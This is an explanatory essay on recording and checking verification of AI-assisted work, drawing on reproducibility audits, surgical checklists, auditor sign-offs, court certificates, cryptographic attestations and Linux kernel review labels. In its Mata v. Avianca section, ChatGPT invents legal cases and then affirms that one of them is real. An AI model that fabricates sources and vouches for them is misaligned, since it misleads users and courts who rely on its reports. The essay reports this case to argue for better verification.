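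According to the AEA Data Editor, the lab that runs the checks started slowly in September 2019 and now handles about 400 articles a year. It has received about 2,791 manuscripts and written 4,470 reports, one for each round of checking. The average of 1.6 rounds per manuscript suggests that many authors had to fix something and resubmit. Most papers need no more than two rounds.

The best before-and-after figures come from another journal, *Management Science*, which introduced a policy on disclosing data and code in 2019. In *Reproducibility in Management Science* (Fišar, Greiner and colleagues, 2023), more than 700 reviewers tried to reproduce nearly 500 articles from before and after the change. Under the policy, reviewers could fully or largely reproduce more than 95% of articles when they had the data and the necessary hardware and software. But at least some of the data was inaccessible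 for 29% of articles, which lowered the success rate across all articles in the study to 68%.

The 95% figure means that a reader who has an article's materials can expect the code to work. Across all articles the figure is 68%, so a reader who picks one at random has about a one in three chance of being unable to confirm its results. A journal that advertised only the 95% would be leaving out the articles that were not checked.

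*New Insights into Reproducibility in Management Science*, a note by one of the project's contributors, reports that only 55% of the materials authors volunteered before the policy were reproducible. Authors who share their code without being told to are probably more careful than average, so the policy's effect may be larger than the gap. However, software from older articles is also harder to run, which makes those articles look less reproducible, and the study can't fully separate these two effects.

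In CODECHECK, a project that Daniel Nüst and Stephen Eglen started, a volunteer runs the code behind a paper and publishes a certificate. The certificate gives the volunteer's name, the date, the figures and tables that the code was supposed to produce, and notes on how well each one matched. The volunteer records problems but isn't expected to investigate or fix them, and doesn't judge whether the method was suitable.

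Such a certificate has most of the parts of a verification record and is limited to a question that one person can answer. A second analyst could write one for the market report's regression in an afternoon. It would reveal a price effect copied from an old version of the script, but not the fact that the script covers only online shops.

### From complete reports to correct ones

None of the checklist studies measured whether a paper's conclusions were correct. Checks that take more work come closer to testing this, but each still leaves something unchecked that could be wrong.

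| Check | What researchers measured | What could still be wrong | Time or cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert requests | Completeness of reporting | A badly run trial that authors describe in full | 87 minutes |
| Nature journals' checklist | Completeness of reporting | An unblinded experiment that authors report as such | No figure |
| Reminders to reviewers | Completeness of reporting | Almost anything, since reporting barely changed | One email |
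| COBPeer | Detection of gaps and switched outcomes | Everything that reviewers find but authors don't fix | Up to 30 minutes |
| statcheck | Agreement between reported numbers | The data, the choice of test | Free, about a second |
| Running the code | Agreement between the code's output and the paper | The data, the method | No figure; 1.6 rounds on average at the economics journals |

In journals that require authors to share data and code, Brodeur et al. (2026) could computationally reproduce more than 85% of published claims, but reproducing a claim does not show that it is correct. When they changed the analyses in reasonable ways, 72% of the estimates that had been statistically significant stayed significant and in the same direction. The median effect was almost exactly as large as the published one.

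An estimate that loses significance under another analysis isn't necessarily wrong, because researchers can reasonably disagree about methods. But a reader who assumed a finding was solid because its code runs would be too confident about more than a quarter of these estimates. More experienced teams also found the estimates less robust, so the result of such a check depends partly on who does it, which is a good reason for a record to include the checker's experience as well as their name.

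A gatekeeper can enforce a checklist without rechecking every entry. The expert at *BMJ Open* spent about 11 minutes on each item. If a client's reviewer took that long to compare one row of the market report's record with its source, checking all 30 claims behind the launch decision would take about five and a half hours, while checking five rows chosen at random would take 55 minutes. If the analyst had invented or made errors in 10 of the 30 entries, a sample of five would include at least one of them 89% of the time. With three bad entries, the chance falls to 43%, so a spot check is more likely to catch an analyst who didn't do the work than one who made a few mistakes.

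The client should choose which rows to check after receiving the completed record, and the analyst should know this in advance. The check can then affect all 30 entries, including the 25 that nobody reopens.

### Language models as gatekeepers

AI could make much of this cheaper. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, built a workflow that downloads a paper's materials, recreates the software environment, runs the code, and compares the results with the estimates in the paper's regression tables. They applied it to 384 empirical studies published in the three top political science journals between 2010 and 2025. A journal that can't afford a lab of undergraduates might be able to afford this workflow, though the workflow would also miss a wrong method, as the lab does.

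Language models should also be good at comparing a paper with a checklist. Even simple text-matching software can find reports of some precautions against bias with a sensitivity and specificity above 80%, according to *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research*. The study's human assessors took 17 months to score and reconcile fewer than 900 articles, which is much too slow for editors who want to know whether their journal's new form is working.

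Language models are bad at noticing omissions when they review a paper freely, as Litvak found with the seven deletions that no system caught. A checklist largely removes that difficulty because questions such as "Does the paper say who was blinded, and where?" give the model a particular sentence to search for. If the model answers yes, it can quote the sentence so that an editor can quickly confirm it.

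The model should read the paper itself rather than rely on the author's answers about it, since authors could sway Goldberg and colleagues' assistant by rewriting their answers. A journal could test this design by repeating the *BMJ Open* trial with a third group, in which a language model writes the requests and an editor deletes the unnecessary ones before sending them. If authors responded to these requests as they did to the expert's, most of the 87 minutes would be saved, and the editor's deletions would show how many of the model's requests were unnecessary.

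## Ticks and signatures compared with what was done

A client can open the yearbook to check the figure in the market report's record, but can't check whether the second analyst opened it on 3 March. The entry for claim 112 is a statement about what the analyst did, so it could be false even if the figure is right. In a few fields, researchers have compared such statements with what people did, by watching them work or asking them for evidence afterwards. The best evidence comes from surgery, where staff have ticked off safety checks with observers or cameras in the room.

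### The surgical checklist and its conflicting results

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its 19-item Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team confirms the items aloud during three pauses. Before the anaesthetic, staff confirm who the patient is and whether they have allergies. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, and the team confirms that the patient has had any antibiotics they need within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that the sponges, needles and instruments have been counted. A surgical team that finds a missing item can still do something about it, whereas authors who fill in a reporting checklist have usually finished their study.

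In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London, New Delhi and rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell by almost half. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and thousands of hospitals adopted it.

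Ontario's health ministry then required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals before the checklist was introduced with a similar number afterwards. Neither deaths nor complications fell significantly, although the hospitals had reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations since June 2010.

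Neither study was randomised. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised stepped-wedge trial at two Norwegian hospitals. Five surgical specialties started using the checklist in random order, so those still waiting served as a comparison. Complications fell by more than a third, and average hospital stays were 0.8 days shorter, according to *Impact of the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist on Patient Safety* (Haugen, Sevdalis and Søfteland, 2019).

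| | Eight hospitals | Ontario | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Before and after | Before and after | Specialties started in random order |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% | "Some reduction", in Haugen's words |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% | 19.9% to 12.4% |
| How staff learned to use the list | Researchers trained local teams and visited every site | Each hospital made its own arrangements | Researchers came to the operating rooms and gave feedback |

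One possible explanation for the Ontario result is that staff ticked the items without doing them. To judge this explanation, we need to know how often that happens.

### What observers and cameras found

Levy, Senter and Hawkins watched operations at a children's hospital for *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012) and found that staff often skipped individual checklist items. The hospital's own figures showed full compliance with the part of the checklist used before the first cut. According to *Paper* (2012), a blog post about the study, staff covered only four of 13 items in most cases.

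Other hospitals have similar problems. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review that included 13 studies of compliance, reports that teams started the checklist in more than 90% of operations but varied widely in how much of it they completed. They did worst at the final pause. Several of the 51 surgical staff interviewed for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* mentioned colleagues marking the checklist as complete when it wasn't.

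The most detailed comparison comes from Copenhagen, where Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, studied 45 gynaecological operations in a room that records video and sound. The hospital's version of the checklist has 28 items, which a nurse ticks in the patient's electronic record. On average, the nurses ticked 89% of the items, but the video showed that the team covered only 47% aloud at the right time.

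| Item | Covered on video | Ticked in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, before the anaesthetic | 100% | 87% |
| Risk that the patient inhales stomach contents | 67% | 69% |
| Whether the patient needs antibiotics | 11% | 69% |
| Team introductions | 7% | 96% |
| Patient's position, before the first cut | 0% | 96% |
| Count of sponges, needles and instruments, at the end | 42% | 100% |

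The percentages in the last row leave out operations without a final pause. The video showed a final pause in 36 operations and the records showed one in 42, so in at least six cases a nurse recorded a pause that never took place.

Some of the ticks were more accurate than they appear in the table. Møller and colleagues counted an item as missed if nobody said it aloud, even if somebody had done it. Staff had in fact checked the anaesthetic machine and the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood. They also counted the sponges aloud in every operation, but usually more than 10 minutes before they finished closing the wound. A nurse who ticked "count complete" was reporting a real count, but it did not cover anything the surgeon used afterwards.

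That is another reason for a verification record to state which version was checked, since an AI model may rewrite claim 112 after an analyst has checked it. It would also help to define exactly which act a tick records, because a nurse may take it to mean "somebody has done this" while a manager takes it to mean "the team confirmed this aloud".

The two percentages in the second row of the table are almost equal, but the totals hide disagreement about individual operations. In 58% of the operations, the video and the record agreed about whether the team had covered the risk. That is barely more than the 56% or so expected if the nurses had ticked 69% of the boxes at random, so a tick was close to worthless as evidence about a particular patient. A consultancy that tests its records only by comparing totals could easily miss this.

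In 31 of the 45 operations, the nurse ticked almost everything in the first part of the list. In the other 14, five items in that part, most of them the anaesthetist's responsibility, were never ticked. It seems likely that some nurses ticked the whole part by habit, while others skipped the anaesthetist's items. Anyone who receives a verification record could look for similar blocks of ticks, such as 40 citations all marked "accurate" with the same time and no notes.

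The study covers one operating room, where the staff had agreed to be recorded. They had worked with the system for nearly a year, so they may have stopped noticing it. If the cameras made them more careful, the gap is probably wider in other rooms.

### Why the checklist worked in some hospitals

If Ontario's staff were ticking boxes like this, the checklist might have failed there because they didn't really use it. Urbach and colleagues consider this possible and cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the list in only 39% of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist, patients' odds of death were 77% lower when staff completed the whole list, but no lower when they completed only part of it.

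A fall of 77% is too large to be credible as the effect of a list of reminders. Teams are more likely to skip items when a patient is bleeding badly or arrives in the middle of the night, and those patients are also more likely to die. Urbach and colleagues make the same point about selection. The Norwegian trial may have a milder form of the problem. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, reports that staff did not comply with the checklist in 25.6% of the operations that should have used it, and that the trial excluded the results of those operations. Nobody looked into why staff had not complied. The review also notes that patients in the checklist group were more likely to be having emergency surgery, which should have made the checklist look worse.

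Differences between the patients may explain part of the conflict. In Ontario, 61% of patients went home the same day and a fifth had eye operations, so there were fewer deaths and complications to prevent. In Haynes and colleagues' four high-income hospitals, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, but this could have been due to chance. The Ontario data are compatible with a reduction of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, but not with a halving. The studies of rich countries therefore disagree less about deaths than their headline results suggest.

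The complication rates are harder to reconcile, because they fell from 10.3% to 7.1% in the four high-income hospitals but hardly changed in Ontario. Urbach and colleagues used administrative data, which can miss complications that a trained observer would record. But missed complications can't explain why the length of hospital stays barely changed or why readmissions didn't fall.

The early results may also have been too optimistic. People often work more carefully when they know they are being studied, and hospitals where a new checklist seems to work are more likely to publish. Two of the eight hospitals in the 2009 study by Haynes and colleagues are relevant here. Haynes and colleagues don't name them in the results, but they tracked six safety steps at each site, such as giving antibiotics on time.

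At one hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics properly rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The first change plausibly caused much of the second. At another hospital, staff took all six steps for 94.1% of patients before the checklist and 94.2% afterwards, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team briefings, which Haynes and colleagues could not measure, may have helped. The fall could also have been due to chance or the effect of being studied.

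The Norwegian researchers also measured what staff did, separately from the checklist. Staff gave antibiotics before the first cut in 68.5% of operations, up from 54.5%, and used warming blankets in 42.4%, up from 35.3%. This is the most convincing evidence that a checklist can do some good, because it shows what changed in the patients' care. Haugen and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect a checklist to improve outcomes unless it improves the work, and that completion rates don't show whether it has.

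The checklist probably helps where it changes what staff do, and Ontario's policy of publishing compliance rates probably changed too little.

The Ontario data can't show whether the checklist failed or staff didn't use it, because the ministry collected only the hospitals' own statements. Critics whom Møller and colleagues cite blame poor training and the short study period. Urbach and colleagues report that 97 of the 101 hospitals had some special programme or education, though it may have been only a handout. They also found no larger benefit in hospitals that adopted the list early, which one might expect to be the keenest. The ministry could have found out what happened by having inspectors watch even a few hundred operations.

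*Surgical Safety Checklists in Children's Surgery* (Roybal, Tsao and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes *compliance*, which is doing the checklist, from *adherence*, which is doing every part of it, and *fidelity*, which is doing it with intent and meaning. For claim 112, an analyst who fills in the row has complied, and the completed row is direct evidence only of that. Adherence also requires opening the yearbook at the cited page, and fidelity requires reading the page to find out whether 14% is right.

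Roybal and colleagues also surveyed 353 children's surgeons in North America. While 93.6% reported checklist compliance at their hospital, only 54.7% thought checklists made patients safer. Some complained that the lists were too long or irrelevant to the operation. One wrote that people "go through the motions but don't really pay attention". Only 38% of the surgeons invited took part, and many of them held leadership positions, so surgeons without such positions may be even less keen on checklists.

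Staff can learn to use a checklist properly. ECRI (2014), an American patient-safety organisation, describes a children's hospital that raised adherence from 30% to 96% of operations in two years. The hospital let staff adapt the list, defined what each item meant, and standardised how teams went through it. At first it had expected surgeons to lead the checklist without telling them what their role was. A consultancy could make the same mistake by adding a "verified" column to its template without telling analysts what belongs in it.

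### Promises to share data

Many research papers include a statement that the authors will share their data on request. In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) requested the data for 1,792 papers with such a statement. Only 122 authors (6.8%) provided the data, and most of the others never replied.

This is weaker evidence of dishonesty than the Copenhagen videos. The statement is a promise, and an author may have meant it when the paper came out. Some emails probably went to old addresses, and some authors may have decided that a stranger's request wasn't "reasonable", which is a vague term. But readers need the data to check a result, and more than nine in 10 requests failed.

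A client can easily run the same test. If the consultancy's record includes "source on file" for 40 citations, the client can ask for three of the files. An analyst who saved the pages can send them in minutes.

### Auditors who sign for skipped steps

The PCAOB sets a stricter rule for financial auditors. Their working papers must make the work clear to an experienced outside auditor and record who did each piece of work, when they finished it, who reviewed it and when. In practice, staff sign off each step of a written programme.

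Some auditors sign off steps they haven't done, which researchers call *premature sign-off*. In *The Independent Auditor's Work Environment* (1978), a survey for a commission set up by the American accounting profession, John Grant Rhode found that more than half of the respondents had done it at some point. The survey is old, and some of them may have done it only once, but people also tend to under-report their own misconduct. Later studies link the practice to tight time budgets, which would also be a problem for an analyst who has a day to check 200 claims.

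In 2021 the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, fined Deloitte's Canadian firm $350,000 because staff had backdated their sign-offs. They did this by changing the date settings on their computers, which the audit software used to date each sign-off. In 2022 the PCAOB fined KPMG's Indian firm $1 million in a case where staff had signed off blank documents that they meant to fill in later.

Auditors who backdated records may still have done the work, but late. We can't estimate from these cases how common the practice is, because regulators inspect only some audits and punish only some of what they find. But the cases show that a record can be false even with a detailed rule, a named signer and a date stamp from software. Anyone who opened the blank documents would have seen at once that they failed the experienced-auditor test, but a list of completed sign-offs would have shown no problem.

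### Signatures, oaths and accountability

A well-known paper by Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman (2012) reported that people were more honest if they signed at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. In one experiment, car insurance customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more miles than those who signed at the bottom, which would have raised their premiums. The idea was attractive because moving a signature costs nothing, and some government agencies adopted it.

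A 2012 paper reported that people are more honest on forms when they sign at the beginning rather than the end, but later experiments did not reproduce the result. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, report five experiments with 4,559 participants and a close repeat of one of the original experiments with another 1,235. Signing first made no difference. The researchers who wrote the 2012 paper took part in this work. In 2021 the blog Data Colada published evidence that somebody had fabricated insurance data in the 2012 paper, and the journal retracted it.

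A court or consultancy therefore has no good reason to care where the signature goes. The failed replications are mainly about the signature's position, though, so they don't show that signing a statement is useless.

The wording of an honesty oath seems to matter. Zickfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, had 21,506 people in Britain and the US play a game in which they could earn more by under-reporting their income for tax. Some first took one of 21 oaths, and others took none. Ten of the oaths significantly improved tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no clear effect, and neither experts nor laypeople could predict which oaths would work best.

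So a certificate could make people somewhat more honest, but only testing can show whether a particular wording works. Players in the game knew their own income, so an honest player only had to report it. An analyst, however, can honestly believe that a figure is right without having looked, and an oath to be truthful won't correct that belief. The oath in a verification record would therefore have to be about what the analyst did ("I opened the yearbook at the cited page"), because the analyst does know that.

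Expecting to answer for the work may be more useful than an oath because it can change how people check. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem or gave wrong advice. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors and were more likely to check the aid against the instruments, which were reliable.

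The study is old, and watching gauges as a student is very different from reading a brief as a lawyer. Even so, it suggests that a signature line alone lacks something the students had, which was the expectation that somebody would ask about their accuracy. A person who signs the 50th certificate of the year, after nobody asked about the first 49, has no such expectation. A consultancy could create that expectation by announcing in advance that it will spot-check the record.

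### Certificates in court

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in the law. This requirement long predates any rule about AI. The lawyers in the best-known AI case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), broke it. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a brief, and it made up several cases. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading any of the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

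LoDuca's signature is like the nurse's tick for an item she didn't witness. A certificate that a human had verified the citations might have made him ask Schwartz how he had checked them. But Schwartz had done a check of sorts, by asking ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was. He could have signed "I have verified the citations" in good faith, but he would have known that "I found and read each case in a legal database" was false.

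None of the current court certificates described earlier is that specific. Even a vague certificate makes punishment easier, because the court can point to a false statement as well as a careless one, but this does not show that it prevents fake citations.

The Florida and Tenth Circuit certificates are too recent to explain much of this year's decline in the number of cases in Damien Charlotin's database. That count is also a poor measure of how many fake citations lawyers file. A case enters the database only after somebody notices the citation and a court mentions it in a decision, which can take months. The count could rise even as lawyers become more careful if more opponents start running briefs through citation checkers, or fall simply because judges get tired of writing about the problem. Calculating a rate would also require the number of AI-assisted filings.

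Courts are adopting certificates at different times, much as the Norwegian specialties adopted the checklist, so a researcher could run a better test. The researcher could compare random filings from several courts before and after each one's rule took effect with filings from courts still without a rule. Software could flag suspicious citations for a person to look up. If 2% of filings contained a fake citation before a rule and 1% after it, the researcher would need about 2,300 filings from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The result would be less reliable than the Norwegian trial's because the courts didn't choose their dates at random, but the test would check the filings themselves instead of relying on signed certificates.

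## Logs and audit trails made by software

In Copenhagen, cameras showed that nurses had ticked off pauses that never took place. A consultancy won't film its analysts, but their software could record much of what they do. It can store every prompt and answer, the model's version, the files opened, each edit, test and approval, and the time of each, without anyone having to fill in a form or remember anything. That would help the many researchers in the Oxford University Press survey who don't record their AI use as they work.

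Most of these events have little to do with checking, though.

### Evidence of a check, and evidence of an open page

| Event in the log | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Prompt, answer and model version | Where a sentence came from |
| Yearbook file open for four minutes | Somebody could have read it |
| Edit to the sentence | Somebody changed the wording, perhaps only for style |
| Click on "approve" | Somebody clicked |
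| Passage copied from the cited page | Somebody found the right page |
| "11%" typed before the program showed the draft | Somebody got the figure without seeing the AI's answer |
| Script rerun, with its output | The code gives this result on these data |

A copied passage, an answer typed in advance and a rerun script are good evidence because each contains something that is hard to produce without doing the check. A log showing that a file was open for four minutes doesn't establish that the analyst read it, since the analyst may have spent that time on the phone. The log can also miss real checks made outside the software, such as consulting a printed yearbook.

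Edits are the easiest logged events to misread, because their number doesn't show how carefully someone checked the work. An analyst who carefully checks a good draft makes few edits, since correct claims don't need changing, while one who only polishes the wording can make hundreds without opening a source. *Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026), which proposes publishing AI logs alongside research papers, nevertheless lists tracked revisions as something that demonstrates human verification.

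### A signed record of one citation

Most of the technical parts needed to turn raw events into a record that others can use already exist. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has a general vocabulary for describing how things came about. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its three basic types. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as draft 4 or the yearbook. An *activity* happens over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity. For claim 112, the activity is the comparison, which used draft 4 and the yearbook, and the agent is the second analyst. The correction is another activity, which produced draft 5.

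In this vocabulary, "used" refers only to the moment someone began using a thing. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes paint but never puts it on the canvas. The artist used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. Similarly, an analyst can open the yearbook and then approve the figure from memory. The vocabulary has no test for whether the source made a difference, so whoever writes the record has to decide.

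It does have an optional link between an activity and a *plan*, the steps the agent intended to follow. A consultancy could link each check to its written procedure for citations, and a reader could then compare the procedure's steps with the events in the log.

The next part ties a statement to an exact version of a file. Programs do this with a *hash*, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing one comma gives a completely different hash. in-toto, a framework for recording how developers build software, uses hashes in its attestations, which are signed statements about a file. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, each statement has a subject (the file and its hash) and can have a predicate, which holds whatever the signer wants to state about the subject. No standard predicate covers the checking of citations, but SLSA's *Software attestations*, guidance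 from a project on software security, recommends inventing a new one where none fits. For claim 112 it might look like this, with shortened hashes and without the line that identifies the format:

```json
{
  "subject": [{
    "name": "market-report-draft-4.docx",
    "digest": {"sha256": "9f2c..."}
  }],
  "predicateType": "urn:example:citation-check:1",
  "predicate": {
    "claim": "112: sales rose 14% last year",
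    "source": {"name": "yearbook.pdf", "page": 41, "sha256": "41ab..."},
    "passage": "Total sales grew by 11%",
    "checker": "second analyst",
    "sawDraftFirst": true,
    "finished": "2026-03-03T14:20:00Z",
    "result": "source gives 11%, not 14%",
    "notChecked": "whether the figure includes imports",
    "previousEntry": "c07e..."
  }
}
```

Software can fill in the file names, hashes and time, and copy the passage the analyst highlights. The analyst still has to enter the result of the check and what was left unchecked, which are the two entries a client most needs.

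The analyst then signs the statement with a private key, a secret number that only the analyst should hold. This produces a small file called an envelope. According to *Evidence Envelope*, documentation from the software company JFrog, it contains the encoded statement, its type and the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly these words. JFrog calls the result "tamper-proof", but "tamper-evident" would be more accurate, because anyone with access to the file can still delete it.

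Correcting claim 112 produces draft 5, which has a different hash, so the statement tied to the old hash no longer matches the current report. That is right for claim 112, because somebody should look at the corrected sentence. But fixing a comma anywhere in the report would also stop the records for the other 199 claims from matching. The consultancy could hash each claim's sentence as well as the whole file, which would show that the wording of most claims hadn't changed. Even then, a claim's meaning can change while its wording stays the same, for example if somebody changes the heading above it from "Online shops" to "All shops".

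### A chain that reveals changes

The last line of the record, "previousEntry", links it to the entry before it. Each entry's hash covers both its own text and the previous entry's hash:

hash of entry n = H(text of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

If somebody later changes the result in entry 57 from "source gives 11%" to "confirmed", the entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 58. To hide the change, the person would have to recalculate every entry from 58 to the end.

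A computer can recompute the chain's hashes in well under a second, and anyone with all the signing keys could re-sign the entries too. So the chain is useful only if somebody outside the consultancy holds a recent hash. The consultancy could email the latest hash to the client every evening. The email would reveal nothing about the report, but the consultancy could no longer rewrite or delete that day's entries without the client being able to find out.

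A chained log would have made backdating harder at Deloitte's Canadian firm, because an entry created in May with a March date would have been missing from the March chain. However, a chain cannot reveal an event that nobody logged.

### Packaging the log with the work

Binkyte and colleagues' package, called an AI Research Object, contains at least the model's identity and settings, the prompts, the outputs and the human edits. They tried it on a literature review, which a language model drafted using only the researchers' notes on papers they had read. They prompted the model to mark any unsupported claim "[NEEDS HUMAN CHECK]" and to finish with a checklist of claims and the papers behind them. That checklist is a good starting point for measuring coverage, although the model could leave claims out of it.

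A one-page card summarises the package. It lists the model (an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1), the temperature setting (0.2), and a 64-character hash of the input notes. Its only sentence about checking is "All interpretations, claims, and references were verified by the authors", which does not identify which author checked what.

The AI Declaration Format is lighter. The Netherlands eScience Center's blog post *Provenance in the age of AI* describes it as a small file that anyone can add to a project in about five minutes. The post's own declaration, dated April 2026, lists the Gemini model that helped write the post and an estimated 0.05 hours of computing time. It labels the work "mostly_human", which is the author's own estimate, and records the review as "review_performed: true", with the type "human_in_the_loop".

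A true-or-false field has the same weakness as a tick, but unlike a paper form, the format comes with a program that checks whether the answers are consistent. The program flags a declaration that denies any AI use and then lists three models.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has a standard for attaching a signed history to photo, video and sound files. The history might show that a particular camera took a picture and that an editor later cropped it. Websites often remove this history from uploaded files, and screenshots don't carry it. If the market report included a photo of an empty shop shelf, an intact history could support the date of the photo, but it couldn't show that the shelf was empty because of high demand.

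### Audit trails in drug laboratories

Drug makers have worked under rules for electronic audit trails since 1997, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its regulation 21 CFR Part 11. It requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that record when an operator creates, changes or deletes an electronic record. A change must not hide the earlier entry. A signed record must also show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship. This last requirement would be worth copying, because it would have made clear what "Accurate" meant in the Australian department's table of footnotes.

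Inspectors and companies often summarise their requirements for data with the acronym ALCOA: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. Software can help a lot with most of these. A login links an entry to a person, a clock records when it was made, and a protected file keeps the original. Software helps much less with accuracy, because a log can meet the other criteria and still contain the wrong weight from a miscalibrated balance.

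FDA inspectors have found that laboratories get around the rules in many ways. Their warning letters describe staff sharing passwords, so that no entry could be traced to one person, and switching off audit trails. Some laboratories ran unofficial "trial" tests of a sample before the official one. If the trial failed, they could adjust something and try again, and the log of the official test would still be genuine. An analyst could do the same by checking claims privately and logging only the checks that came out well.

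In 2005 FDA inspectors found that analysts at Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, had manipulated failing test results until they passed. The laboratory's software had an audit trail, but the company's quality unit hadn't reviewed it before releasing batches. Able recalled all its products. The FDA's guidance *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) now advises anyone who reviews a record to also review the audit trail of changes to it.

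### Review labels in the Linux kernel

Programmers have a much lighter way of recording review. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, submit changes called patches, and the permanent history of each accepted patch carries short labels with people's names. Corbet (2007), in *RFC*, opened a discussion about the exact meaning of one label, Reviewed-by, which developers had proposed to document the oversight a patch had received.

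The Linux kernel's *Fill out information on patch tags in SubmittingPatches* defines its tags fairly strictly. Tested-by means that the named person successfully tested the patch in some environment. A person who gives a Reviewed-by states that they carried out a technical review and passed on any problems or questions. In *Re* (2007), a reply to Corbet, a developer valued Tested-by above Acked-by, a looser sign of approval, because Tested-by implies that "I did something that exercised the patch, and it didn't explode". The developer wrote that an Acked-by may come from someone who read only the summary.

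The kernel's documentation added a label for AI assistance, Assisted-by, in January 2026 and dropped it in October. At first the label had to name the tool and the model version. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, objected that this was free advertising for software companies and added "little or no useful information", and proposed "Assisted-by: LLM" instead. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, noted that at least one maintainer (the people who accept patches) was removing the labels before applying patches. Another developer in that thread suggested adding what the model had done, such as design or tests. In the discussion that Brauner (2026), in *Re*, answered, somebody had offered a list of sample labels. The last one, presumably a joke, was "everything and I have no clue what any in here does", and a reviewer would have learned more from it than from any other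 label on the list.

In a July message quoted in *Re*, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, defended the label as useful for many patches. By October he supported removing it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Only about 10% of 18,533 changes carried the label, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the rule and others left the label off deliberately, so a missing label was little evidence that a change had been made without AI.

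Maintainers still want to know how a patch came about, but contributors can explain this in the cover letter instead of the permanent history, according to a news report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post. LPAR complains that nobody will now be able to tell whether AI-written code caused a defect. The worry is fair, but a label couldn't have settled the question either, because most users of AI left it off.

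The rules on checking are more demanding than the label was. The September version of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code. It forbids AI tools to add Signed-off-by, the line that certifies a contributor's right to submit the code. An AI tool that finds a bug must try to reproduce it and must say if it couldn't build or test the fix, because maintainers "waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes".

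Because the labels are public and have a fixed form, anyone can count them. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, did so for fixes to code more than 180 days old, after AI tools had set off a surge in the discovery of old bugs:

| | April–September 2025 | April–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 4,498 | 13,562 |
| With Reviewed-by | 54% | 49% |
| With Tested-by | 11.8% | 6.9% |
| Different reviewers | 785 | 1,188 |
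| Review labels per reviewer | 4.2 | 7.2 |

Reviewers nearly kept up, but testers fell behind. The number of fixes without a review label rose from about 2,050 to about 6,960. The median time from writing a fix to accepting it rose only slightly, from 4.8 days in 2025 to 5.2 days in May to October 2026, though most of that time was probably spent waiting rather than reading.

These figures measure only recorded checking, and a maintainer can review a patch without adding a label. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the kernel also has a new patch-review bot, Sashiko, and that developers run several AI models on each patch to filter out invented problems. The share of human labels could therefore fall even if the total amount of checking increased.

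The labels also don't show whether reviews find errors. Among fixes not classed as security fixes, repairs within 90 days fell from 0.039 per fix in 2025 to 0.022 in the summer of 2026. They should have risen if thinner review had let more mistakes through. Beale considers several explanations for the fall, including that everybody was busy with old bugs and hadn't yet looked at the new code.

Beale's own paper is a good example of detailed disclosure. According to a footnote, Anthropic's Claude Fable models collected and analysed all the data, one of them wrote almost all the text, and models from two other companies reviewed drafts. The footnote doesn't mention a human check of the numbers, but the kernel's history is public, so readers can recount the labels.

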